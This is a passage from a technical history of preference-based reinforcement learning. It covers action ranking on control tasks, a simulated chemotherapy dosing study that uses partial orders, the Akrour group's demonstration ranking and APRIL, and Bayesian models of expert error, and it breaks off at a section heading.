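Nine actions form 36 pairs. The ranking method therefore obtained about 20 comparisons from an average state on the pendulum, against 2 for the ordinary method, and about 10 against 1 on the mountain car. The share of usable states rises slightly for the ranking method because a finer set of actions still includes the coarse ones, so any pair that differed clearly before is still available. The results vary a lot around the averages, especially on the mountain car, where the figure of 0.54 has a spread of ±0.27. The journal paper gives no shares for 17 actions, the hardest case.

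The success rates pool all 75 combinations, including those with very few states and roll-outs. They show how well each method works across a range of settings, which helps an engineer who cannot test them all, but they don't show how the methods would compare after careful tuning.

Cheng and colleagues also tried comparing just two randomly chosen actions in each state. For a given number of preferences, this worked about as well as comparing all of them, but it required more simulation, because rolling out five actions from one state can yield ten comparisons, while rolling out two yields only one. The extra simulation might matter less with a human judge, since a person's time depends on the number of comparisons and simulated steps take little computation.

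### Chemotherapy without a price on death

On the pendulum and the mountain car, the program derived its preferences from numerical returns, but the cancer study did not need a single number. It used a simulation that Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng published in 2009, in which a policy chooses a patient's chemotherapy dose each month for six months. The simulation models cancer in general rather than a specific type.

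The state consists of the tumour's size Y and the toxicity X, a measure of how much the treatment is harming the patient. With D as the dose, between 0 and 1, the monthly changes are

change in Y = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5), as long as Y is above 0

change in X = 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. Consider a patient with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the maximum dose, the tumour has shrunk to 0.975 and toxicity has risen to 1.25. On a dose of 0.1, the tumour grows to 2.055 and toxicity falls to 0.17.

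The risk of death depends on the sum of the two. A patient whose sum stays at 2 for a month has a 13% chance of dying in that month, and one whose sum stays at 4 has a 63% chance. In the example, the sum after one month is 2.225 with either dose, because the dose terms cancel as long as some tumour remains. The dose therefore affects survival only in later months, and comparing patients after a single month would be a poor way to tell which dose was safer.

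Zhao and colleagues had trained their policy with an ordinary reward, which required four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death. They noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. The −60 also determines how much added risk of death other benefits can offset, and few doctors would want to defend that number. A treatment that adds a 10% risk of death loses 6 points on average, so it comes out ahead if it gains more than 6 points elsewhere.

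Cheng and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two treatments:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, the first is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during the six months and the final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.
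- If each treatment is better on one of these two measures, they are incomparable.

A treatment with a peak toxicity of 2 and a final tumour size of 1 beats one with 3 and 1.5, because it is lower on both measures. Neither can be ranked against a treatment with a toxicity of 1 and a tumour size of 3, which is less toxic but leaves a larger tumour. A relation that leaves some pairs incomparable is called a partial order. Calling two treatments incomparable does not mean that they are equally good. A single numerical reward cannot leave a pair unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

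### Comparing uncertain treatments

The same policy can lead to different outcomes for similar patients, so comparing policies means comparing the probabilities of their outcomes. Because the outcomes are only partially ordered, there is no average return to compare. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead used a generalised form of stochastic dominance that William Massey had proposed in 1987.

In the ordinary form, one policy dominates another if, for every level of quality, it is at least as likely to reach that level or better. The generalised form makes the same check for every outcome, counting only outcomes that the partial order ranks at least as high. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a numerical example with four outcomes. The descriptions in this table are added to connect it to the cancer study:

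| Outcome | Probability, policy 1 | Probability, policy 2 | At least this good, policy 1 | At least this good, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large tumour, high toxicity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: small tumour, high toxicity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C: large tumour, low toxicity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D: small tumour, low toxicity | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Because outcomes B and C are incomparable, the chance of doing at least as well as B is the chance of B or D, which is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for policy 1. Policy 1's chance is at least as high as policy 2's in every row, so policy 1 dominates policy 2. If one policy always led to B and another always to C, neither would dominate the other. There may then be several optimal policies, meaning that no other policy dominates them.

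The experiment used a simpler test. For each pair of doses in a state, the program ran ten pairs of roll-outs and applied the rule to each pair. It stored a preference if one dose won significantly more often than the other, using a sign test at the 0.1 level. If the test was one-sided and all ten pairs were comparable, a dose needed eight wins. This test is closer to the 2011 paper's definition, in which one action is better than another if its roll-out is more likely to win than to lose. That criterion can disagree with dominance. Dominance is transitive under Massey's conditions, but when actions are compared by which wins more often, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as happens with some specially numbered dice.

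### Results for the simulated patients

The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients with four possible doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Cheng and colleagues then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, comparing it with four policies that each gave a fixed dose and one that picked a dose at random each month.

None of the six policies beat another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. A stricter test also allows mixtures, which randomly assign each patient to one of the constant doses. At least one mixture did better than random monthly dosing, but none did better than the learned policy. Adjusting the dose to the patient's state therefore achieved a result that no constant dose or mixture of them could match.

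The journal version also compared death rates. The learned policy had the best average rank, and Fürnkranz and colleagues reported that the differences were statistically significant. They published the ranks but not the death rates, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The study shows that a program can learn a sensible dosing policy without assigning a numerical value to death. But neither paper compared the learned policy with one trained on the original reward, so it is unknown whether the result is better than Zhao and colleagues' policy. Reinforcement learning for cancer treatment still depends on reliable simulators and clinical validation, according to a later review, *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*.

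### What a human judge would face

Fürnkranz and colleagues computed the pendulum and mountain car preferences from rewards because they could not otherwise have compared their method with ordinary policy iteration. In the cancer study, a program applied the same rule to every pair of treatments. The experiments therefore support the claims that incomplete comparisons are enough to train a policy and that discarding them is wasteful, but they provide no evidence that people can supply such comparisons accurately.

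The number of comparisons would also be a problem. Even the smallest pendulum setting, with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 roll-outs per action, has 30 pairs of actions per round. A person who judged ten pairs of roll-outs for each pair of actions would make 300 judgements per round, and training could last up to ten rounds. In the cancer study, four doses form six pairs, so each state would require 60 judgements. For 1,000 patients, that is 60,000 judgements per round, even if the program compares doses only at the start of treatment.

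Wirth and colleagues point out that the method makes action preferences easier to give in one respect, because a person could watch what happens after each action under a known policy instead of predicting it. They also describe two later variants that need fewer preferences. These variants use a comparison between two runs to infer preferences at states along those runs, at the risk of crediting the wrong action. Other researchers asked for comparisons between whole policies instead, and also tested their approach on the cancer simulation.

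Fürnkranz and colleagues had annotated chess games in mind as a source of real human judgements. Commentators mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and mark positions as better for one side or the other, without attaching numbers. In 2012 the group was still working on how to use these annotations. Its algorithm needs comparisons at states that it selects during training, but the annotations cover only positions that commentators have already discussed. Roll-outs could supply the missing comparisons, but in chess they are unreliable when the policy used to play them is weak.

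## Ranking whole demonstrations, 2011 to 2012

The action-ranking method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and the expert has to compare actions in each of those states separately. At the conference where Cheng and colleagues presented that method, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag of the Université Paris-Sud proposed ranking whole policies instead, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They had a robot carry out a complete run of a policy and asked the expert only how that run compared with earlier ones. They called each run a demonstration, though the robot, rather than the person, gave it.

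### Robots that nobody can imitate

The group was interested in swarm robotics, in which many small, unreliable robots work together. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation because the amount needed grows faster than the number of robots. The simulation is also inaccurate because manufacturing tolerances make each robot slightly different. Demonstrating the task is just as hard, since a person can hardly play the part of one robot, and often nobody knows what the individual robots should do. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing the behaviour of a single ant so that the colony completes a given task. However, someone watching the swarm can still see which of two attempts went better.

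Researchers have since found ways to use demonstrations for swarms. *Show me what you want* (2023) does so with inverse reinforcement learning, and reviews earlier work in which the demonstrations came from simulated particles or already programmed robots. *EgoSwarm* (2026) uses demonstrations by groups of people, with tests on real robots that hand over objects, carry loads together and handle large deformable materials. People can do these tasks themselves, so the original argument still applies to swarm behaviour with no human equivalent. For example, *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) uses human feedback to find behaviours that the person did not know a swarm could produce, though with tests only in simulation.

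### One run in seventy

In the 2011 robot experiments, each policy was a small neural network, a formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network had 121 weights and turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Learning goes round a loop of four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy for a fixed number of time steps.
2. The expert places this run in a ranking of all the runs so far.
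3. The program fits a function that gives higher-ranked runs higher scores.
4. In self-training, the program makes random variations of a policy's network weights, has the robot run each variation, and scores the results with the fitted function plus a bonus for novelty. It keeps the best one and varies that in turn. The final winner becomes the next demonstration.

In one experiment, self-training consisted of ten rounds with seven variations each, so the expert saw only about one run in seventy and the fitted function scored the rest.

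A robot with random network weights rarely does anything worth ranking, so the program chooses the first two demonstrations differently from the rest. It generates a set of random policies and starts with the one that spreads the robot's time most evenly over many different sensor readings. The second demonstration uses the policy that differs most from the first.

### Describing behaviour by sensor readings

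The scoring function takes a list of numbers describing each run. An engineer could supply features such as the distance to the goal, but a robot cannot measure that distance without a simulator or an outside observer. Akrour and colleagues therefore used only the robot's log of its sensor and motor values.

The program sorts these readings into clusters as they arrive. For each new reading, it finds the largest difference in any single value between that reading and each existing cluster centre. If this difference is more than a threshold ε for every centre, the reading becomes the centre of a new cluster. For a robot with two sensors and ε = 0.45, a first reading of (0.9, 0.1) starts a cluster. A reading of (0.7, 0.3) differs by at most 0.2 and joins that cluster, while (0.2, 0.1) differs by 0.7 and starts a second one.

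The description of a run is the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster:

μ[i] = (number of steps with a reading within ε of centre i) / (number of steps in the run)

If a run has 1,500 of its 2,000 steps in the first cluster and 500 in the second, its description is (0.75, 0.25). If a later run adds a third cluster, the old description becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the expert's earlier rankings remain usable.

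This behavioural representation requires no knowledge of the task, but it doesn't record the order of events, so a robot that collects an object and then visits a charging station may have the same description as one that does so in reverse. It also cannot separate two places that look the same to the sensors. A smaller ε would help with some of these cases but would create many more clusters. If the readings vary in ten independent ways, halving ε could multiply the number of clusters by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Akrour and colleagues regarded this growth as the method's main limitation. With ε at 0.45, their robots needed fewer than 1,000 clusters.

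### Fitting a score to the ranking

The score of a run is a weighted sum of its description, J(μ) = w · μ, with one weight for each cluster. To find the weights, the program solves a standard problem known as a ranking support vector machine, or ranking SVM:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which run i ranks above run j

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each higher-ranked run should score at least 1 more than each lower-ranked one, and ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short. If the gap is 1.5, the shortfall is 0. If it is 0.4, the shortfall is 0.6, and if the scores are in the wrong order by 1, the shortfall is 2. The constant C sets how much reducing the shortfalls matters relative to keeping the weights small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, the penalty for an answer never reaches zero, however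 large the gap in returns.

A ranking of t runs contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs, so 39 runs provide 741 constraints. Wirth and colleagues point out that scoring a whole run at once also avoids having to decide which steps deserve the credit. The fitted weights do give each cluster a value, but only relative to the policies the expert has seen. A cluster that distinguishes good runs from bad ones early in training may lose its weight later, once every candidate visits it.

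### Why the robot needs a reason to explore

RiverSwim is an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand. An agent starts at the left end of a row of N states and moves left or right, trying to reach the right end. For this problem, Akrour and colleagues recorded only whether a run visited each state. A policy that gets as far as state 5 has a 1 for states 1 to 5 and a 0 for the rest, and the expert prefers whichever policy gets further.

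Suppose the expert has ranked three policies that reach states 2, 5 and 9. The second policy visits every state the first one does plus states 3 to 5, so the weights on those three states must add up to at least 1. Any split would satisfy the ranking, but an equal split gives the smallest sum of squares, which is 1/3 for three weights of 1/3 and 1 for a single weight of 1. The third policy adds states 6 to 9, which share a total weight of 1 in the same way.

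| States | Weight on each |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 1/3 |
| 6 to 9 | 1/4 |
| 10 and above | 0 |

The three policies score 0, 1 and 2. (With t ranked policies the weights add up to t − 1, although the paper's formal statement gives t, apparently a mistake.) A policy that reaches state 7 scores 1.5, even though the expert has never seen that policy. But a policy that reaches state 10 scores 2, the same as one that stops at 9. No ranked run has visited state 10, so the fitted function gives it zero weight and the agent has no reason to go past state 9.

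The program therefore adds an exploration term and chooses the candidate with the highest value of

F(μ) = J(μ) + α E(μ)

where E measures how different the candidate is from the most similar policy in the archive, the collection of past demonstrations. To compare two policies, let a be the number of states that only the first visits, b the number that only the second visits, and c the number that both visit. The difference is

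(a + b − c) / (√(a + c) √(b + c))

A policy compared with itself gets −1, the lowest possible value. For a new policy that reaches state 10, the closest match in the archive is the policy that reaches state 9, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 9. The difference is −8/√90, or −0.84. The new policy therefore has F = 2 − 0.84α and the old one has F = 2 − α, so the program selects the new one.

If α is too large, the program can show the expert a worse policy because it is new. For example, a policy that reaches state 7 is also new to the archive and has a difference of −0.63, but its novelty outweighs its lower score when α is above about 2.3. The program increases α when a new policy beats its predecessor and gradually reduces it otherwise.

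Akrour and colleagues proved that, for a small enough α, the program will select a policy that gets exactly one state further once it generates one. Each attempt has a probability of at least 1/(eN) of generating such a policy, or about 1.8% with 20 states. The proof depends on a description that records exactly what the expert cares about, which a robot's sensor readings may not do.

### The maze and the pair of robots

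A program supplied all the expert's answers in the experiments. Akrour and colleagues compared the full method with several alternatives and averaged each result over 41 runs. One alternative used the expert's answers directly to choose between candidates, without fitting a score. Another, novelty search, did not use these answers and looked for behaviour unlike anything it had already tried.

In a two-dimensional version of RiverSwim on a 4 × 4 grid, novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while the full method took about 30. On such a small grid, trying something different each time is enough to find one. But novelty search found only 2 optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, while the full method found about 25.

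The maze task was harder. A robot had 2,000 steps to reach a target zone about 1,000 steps away by the best route. Its infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so their readings were the same everywhere far from a wall. The simulated expert preferred the run that came closer to the target or got there sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 steps. The robot reached the target after an average of 39 demonstrations with the fitted score and 140 without it. Novelty search did worse than both.

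In the last experiment, two robots running the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. The expert counted the tiles that either robot explored while the other was within 100 units. The task is difficult to learn from scratch because the robots start in random positions, most policies send them apart, and their sensors can barely distinguish another robot from an obstacle. The fitted score cut the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The special choice of the first two demonstrations made little difference in either robot task, and it may have been a disadvantage by the end of this one.

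When the group fitted the score to the 121 network weights instead of the time spent in each cluster, the robot learned very little in the maze and did no better than without a fitted score. In their paper the following year, they explained that a small change in a network's weights can have a huge effect on behaviour. For example, a robot that now turns right at an obstacle instead of left may end up in a different part of the maze. Two networks with almost identical weights can therefore deserve very different ranks, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

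The number of demonstrations understates the expert's work, because the expert has to place each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones. One way is to compare the new run with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 39 runs this way takes up to 171 comparisons, which is easy for a program, but a person has to remember or rewatch the old runs.

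### A simulator-free method in a simulator

Akrour and colleagues presented their method as a way to train robots without a simulator, but they obtained all their results in one. They used Roborobo, a publicly available program, so that other researchers could reproduce the experiments. Their claim holds in the narrower sense that the learner had access only to the robot's own readings, not to the simulator's information about the maze.

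Self-training would be a serious obstacle on a physical robot. With 70 runs before each new demonstration, reaching the target in the maze took about 2,600 runs, or more than 5 million time steps. At ten steps per second, a real robot would need about six days of continuous driving, and someone would have to carry it back to the start after each run. The version without a fitted score showed its candidates directly to the expert, so it needed roughly 140 runs in total, one for each demonstration. The fitted score saved about 100 demonstrations but required some 2,500 extra runs, which is worthwhile only when runs are quick and easy to do. Wirth and colleagues likewise note that this whole family of methods in principle needs only a robot that can execute a policy, but uses so many runs that researchers often assume a simulator.

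The simulated expert may also judge differently from a real one, because it used exact distances, times and tile counts from the simulator. A person watching two small robots in an arena would have to estimate these by eye. Akrour (2024) said in a talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, that little was known about how well simulated users matched real ones.

### Choosing a demonstration that might win

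*APRIL: Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) changed how the program chooses what to show next, with the aim of needing as few answers from the expert as possible. The expert now compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far, and so gives one answer per demonstration.

The 2011 method finds one list of weights, but many other lists fit the same rankings. In the RiverSwim example, a weight of 1 on each of states 5 and 9 fits the ranking as well as spreading the weight out. So does a list that also gives state 10 a weight of 3, because no ranked policy has visited that state. APRIL considers every list that fits the expert's answers, a set called the version space. Since this set includes lists that give weight to unvisited states, the program no longer needs a separate exploration bonus.

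To compare candidates, APRIL uses a criterion called the expected utility of selection, which Viappiani and Boutilier had developed for online recommendation systems. If u is the candidate's run and u* the best run so far, then

EUS(u) = average of max(w · u, w · u*) over all w in the version space

The criterion takes the larger of the two scores because the expert will keep whichever run is better. Suppose the version space contains only four utility functions, all equally likely:

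| Run | Score under functions 1 and 2 | Score under functions 3 and 4 | Average score | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Candidate A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Candidate B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Candidate C | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.05 |

Candidate A has the highest average score, but APRIL would demonstrate B. If the expert prefers B, only functions 1 and 2 remain, and B scores 9 under both. If the expert rejects B, the old run, which scores 5, is still available, and APRIL has used only one of the expert's answers.

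Candidate C shows why the program considers more than how informative a question is. An answer about C would also eliminate half of the functions, so it would reveal as much about the expert's aims as an answer about B. But the best available run would hardly improve, whatever the answer. Akrour and colleagues wanted an accurate model of the expert only as a means to a competent policy.

Later researchers have given the criterion more theoretical support. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) contains a proof that, if the expert makes no errors and only one question remains, the best question is the pair of options with the highest expected utility of selection. In *qEUBO* (2023), Astudillo, Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how much this choice can lose when some answers are wrong. For larger sets of options, *Personalized Algorithmic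 Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) cites a guarantee that, under some assumptions about how people respond, building the set by adding the best option one at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. None of these results covers APRIL, because the program can only approximate the criterion.

### Two approximations

With hundreds of clusters, averaging over the whole version space would take far too long. APRIL instead splits the space into two parts, one where a candidate run scores higher than the best run so far and one where it scores lower. The exact calculation requires the average weights in each part and the probability that the expert's true utility lies there.

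The program uses a ranking SVM solution in place of the average weights. It fits one list of weights, w⁺, to the past rankings plus the assumption that the expert prefers the candidate, and another, w⁻, to the past rankings plus the opposite assumption. An SVM solution corresponds to the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. This centre is usually close to the region's centre of mass when there are not too many dimensions.

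For the probabilities, the program uses the quantity that the SVM minimises, written F in the 2012 paper (not the selection score F from 2011). A high value means that only large weights or many shortfalls could satisfy the rankings, which suggests a narrow region and a low probability. The approximate criterion is

AEUS(u) = (1/F⁺)(w⁺ · u) + (1/F⁻)(w⁻ · u*)

If F⁺ is 2 and F⁻ is 4, the case where the candidate wins counts twice as much as the case where it loses. With scores of 3 and 2, the total is 3/2 + 2/4 = 2. When a policy's behaviour varies from run to run, the program averages this total over several runs.

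Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem with a hidden list of weights and 1,000 random points to choose from, in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. The approximation came close to a direct estimate from 10,000 sampled weight lists and became gradually less accurate as dimensions were added. Picking points at random worked clearly worse with few dimensions but about as well with many. Robots like those of 2011, whose descriptions had up to 1,000 clusters, are well outside the range tested.

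The group also assumed that some list of weights would always agree with every answer, because there are far fewer answers than clusters. A mistaken answer therefore produces no visible contradiction, so the program fits it like any other and discards the correct utility functions. The same researchers later studied experts who make mistakes and worked with physical robots.

### Fifteen answers against one perfect run

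Akrour and colleagues ran their main test on the mountain car and the simulated cancer treatment, averaging the results over 101 runs. They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert's trajectory at the start, and with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that varies its best candidates. They wanted to know how many one-bit answers APRIL would need to match a learner that had started with an expert's demonstration.

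On the mountain car, the simulated expert preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after 7 rounds on average, and APRIL reached the same level after about 15 rankings. Akrour and colleagues attributed the relatively slow progress of inverse reinforcement learning to the lack of expert-designed features. The run ends when the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears in the description, and the learner has to work out that every other state is undesirable.

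In their version of the cancer task, the policy could choose any dose between 0 and 1 instead of four fixed levels, treatment lasted twelve months instead of six, and some tests added random noise to the patient's condition. Inverse reinforcement learning solved this task by the second round, perhaps because a well-treated patient spends most of the time with no tumour and no toxicity, which makes that state easy to identify as the goal. APRIL again caught up after about 15 rankings. CMA-ES did not catch up on either task within the rounds tested.

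The simulated expert in the cancer task preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. This weights a unit of tumour size and a unit of toxicity equally, the kind of trade-off that Cheng and colleagues had avoided. Akrour and colleagues did not explain how their expert accounted for patients who died.

Fifteen answers is very few, but both tasks have only two state variables, and the answers contained no errors. The 2012 experiments did not compare APRIL with the 2011 method on either task, so they do not show how many answers the new criterion saved. In his 2024 talk, Akrour estimated that later methods based on deep networks need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than the early methods that actively chose their questions. Part of that difference must be because the later methods attempt harder tasks.

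### Whole runs or fragments

Both papers end by qualifying their central assumption, since an expert who likes or dislikes a run may be reacting to only a fragment of it, such as one neat turn or a collision. Akrour and colleagues suggested treating this as multiple-instance learning, in which a program receives one label for a collection of items and has to work out which items account for it. The expert would still judge complete runs, and the program would find the fragments that mattered.

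Most later researchers showed people the fragments directly. *DAPPER* (2025), which proposes comparisons between policies for teaching robot skills, describes clips of a set length as the normal form of query. *UBP2* (2026) draws its segments from anywhere in a trajectory. A short clip narrows down what the person could be reacting to, but it may leave out the consequences. Some researchers still work with whole runs, and *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) identifies credit assignment as the central difficulty.

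In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) carried out something close to the original suggestion, but they used numerical scores for whole runs instead of rankings, and the scores came from a program instead of a person. Their neural network had a memory, so the value it assigned to a moment could depend on what came before. In one task, an agent gets no reward for reaching a treasure unless it has already collected a key, and the state contains only the agent's position. The time spent in each place would be the same whether the agent visited the key or the treasure first, so the two runs would have been indistinguishable under the 2011 description. On such tasks, agents trained with the learned rewards could match agents that were given the hidden information and the true reward.

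## Learning from experts who make mistakes, 2012 to 2016

APRIL keeps only the utility functions that agree with all of the expert's answers, so a single mistake can eliminate the right one. From 2012, researchers began to use probabilities instead. The learner gives each candidate function or policy a prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update it after each answer. An answer that contradicts a candidate lowers its probability by an amount that depends on how often the learner assumes the expert is wrong.

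### What one wrong answer does

Suppose there are two candidate utility functions, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Function A scores run 1 higher and B scores run 2 higher. The expert prefers run 2, which contradicts A. If the learner assumes that 5% of answers are wrong, this answer has a probability of 0.05 if A is correct and 0.95 if B is. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | answer) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.05

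With an assumed error rate of 30%, the same calculation gives 0.30.

Suppose that A was correct and the expert made a mistake. The table shows how the probability of A changes as the expert correctly answers more queries on which A and B disagree.

| Assumed error rate | After the mistake | After 1 correct answer | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No function left | – | – |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
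| 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

A learner that assumes no errors discards A after the mistake and B after the next answer. A learner that assumes a 5% error rate recovers quickly if the expert really is reliable, but right after the mistake it is almost certain of the wrong function and uses it to choose its next demonstration. A learner that assumes a 30% error rate is never so badly misled by one answer, but it needs more answers to become confident.

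A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people are more likely to misrank two runs of similar quality than a good run and a terrible one. The methods of this period therefore made the chance of a mistake depend on how close the two runs were in quality.

### Guessing the policy the expert has in mind

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), applied Bayes' rule to policies instead of utility functions. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind, which the learner has to identify. Each query shows the expert two short clips that start in the same state, and the expert picks the one that looks more like the target behaviour. Wilson and colleagues thought people would find short clips easier to judge than the complete runs that Akrour and colleagues used in 2011.

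The choice model needs a measure of how far a clip is from the target. For two clips of equal length, the distance is

distance = Σ (‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖)

where s and a are the state and action in one clip, s′ and a′ are those at the same step in the other, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. Because the target policy may act partly at random, d₁ is the average distance between clip 1 and the runs that the target policy would produce from the same starting state, and d₂ is the same for clip 2. Then

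P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. Wilson and colleagues set σ to 1. If the clips are at distances 3 and 4 from the target, the expert picks the closer one with probability 0.84. If the distances are 3 and 3.1, the probability is only 0.54.

A policy in this system is a list of 12 to 100 numbers that determine how likely each action is in each state. No simple formula gives the probabilities of all such lists, so the program samples policies with a method that moves towards those that fit the answers well. The most probable policy in the sample is the learner's best guess.

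The distance measure is the weakest part of this design. Wirth and colleagues object in their 2017 survey that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of knowledge about the task, and that straight-line distance works poorly when the state consists of many numbers. The measure also penalises behaviour that differs from the target policy's without being worse. If a car backs further up the left slope than it would under the target policy, the difference counts against it, even if it reaches the goal just as soon. A person who can recognise good driving but has no particular way of driving in mind might well judge the two drives equally good.

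### Choosing which clips to show

Wilson and colleagues proposed two methods for active query selection. Both begin with a random starting state and two policies drawn from the learner's current sample.

In query by disagreement, the program simulates both policies from that state and measures the average distance between their clips. If the distance exceeds a threshold (about 1.64 with σ = 1), it shows the expert a clip from each. Otherwise it tries another state and another pair. If no pair passes after a set number of attempts, it uses the pair that differed most. This spares the expert from comparing clips that look almost the same.

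The other method, expected belief change, generates a set of possible queries and calculates how much each would change the learner's probabilities. For each possible answer, the program adds up the changes over all policies and weights the total by how likely that answer is. In the example of A and B with a 5% error rate, either answer moves the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.05, a total change of 0.9. With a 30% error rate, the change is 0.4. A query on which A and B predict the same answer changes nothing, so the program would not ask it. This method took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

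Both methods depend on the distribution from which the program draws starting states. An engineer can choose a distribution that excludes pointless situations, such as a bicycle that has already crashed, but has to know which situations are pointless.

### Fifty queries or five hundred

The experiments covered the mountain car, the cart-pole, bicycle balancing and the acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar and has to swing up until it is vertical above the bar, using only a motor at the joint between its links. Most clips lasted 10 steps, but bicycle clips lasted 300, which is only a few seconds of riding.

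The learner found the target policy on all four tasks, even when it chose its queries at random. On the mountain car, random selection needed more than 500 queries to match what expected belief change achieved with 50. Active selection also helped a good deal on the cart-pole. Many policies on these two tasks behave almost identically, so random queries often showed clips that were hard to tell apart or that resembled earlier ones.

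On the acrobot, random selection needed only 25 queries, which left little room for active selection to improve on it. Random selection also did nearly as well as active selection on the bicycle. Wilson and colleagues attributed this to the long clips and to starting states close to balance, from which a bad rider is easy to tell from a good one. From most other states, the bicycle falls whatever the rider does.

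The expert was a program that measured each clip's distance from a hand-designed target policy with the formula above, then added random errors, so its answers matched the learner's assumptions exactly. The results show that the inference works and that choosing queries well can reduce the number needed by a factor of ten. The experiments did not test whether people judge clips by their distance from a target policy, or whether their mistakes follow a normal distribution.

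### A threshold for mistakes

When Akrour and colleagues tried APRIL on a physical robot, they found that they could not ignore the expert's mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described a revised method, interactive Bayesian policy search, in two 2013 papers, *Interactive Robot Education* and *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. The method keeps APRIL's weighted-sum utility functions and still chooses demonstrations by expected utility of selection, but it gives each utility function a probability.

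Its noise model covers both real mistakes and the careless answers people give when two runs are equally bad. Let z be the difference in true utility between run 1 and run 2. If the difference is larger than a threshold δ, the expert always answers correctly. If it is smaller,

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/2 + z / (2δ)

With a threshold of 1, the expert picks the better run 75% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 55% when it is 0.1.

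The learner doesn't know δ. It assumes that each answer has its own threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over these thresholds gives, for gaps smaller than M,

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

Akrour and colleagues preferred separate thresholds to a single fixed one because one unusually large mistake could otherwise prevent the robot from identifying the right function. Separate thresholds also allow for an expert who changes their mind, or for several people taking turns, but the robot may learn more slowly from a consistent expert.

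The table compares the probability of a wrong answer under four choice models. The scales are arbitrary, and Wilson and colleagues define the gap as a difference in distance from the target, so only the changes within each row are meaningful.

| Model | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate of 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
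| Wilson and colleagues, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
| Akrour and colleagues, M = 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The last three models all make it very unlikely or impossible that someone presses the wrong button after watching two obviously different runs. The threshold model rules out mistakes on gaps larger than M, so one such mistake would eliminate the true utility function, as it would in APRIL. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues addressed this by including in their model a constant 10% chance that the person answers at random.

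The threshold model makes it easy to calculate the expected loss from one choice, which is the gap z times the probability of a wrong answer. The loss is small when the gap is small, and also when the gap is large, because the expert then rarely makes a mistake. It is largest at a gap of about 0.28M, where the expert errs 18% of the time and the average loss is 0.05M. Akrour and colleagues therefore let the program choose demonstrations as if the expert made no mistakes, which is simpler to compute, and allowed for mistakes only when updating the probabilities.

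### Five trials with an e-puck

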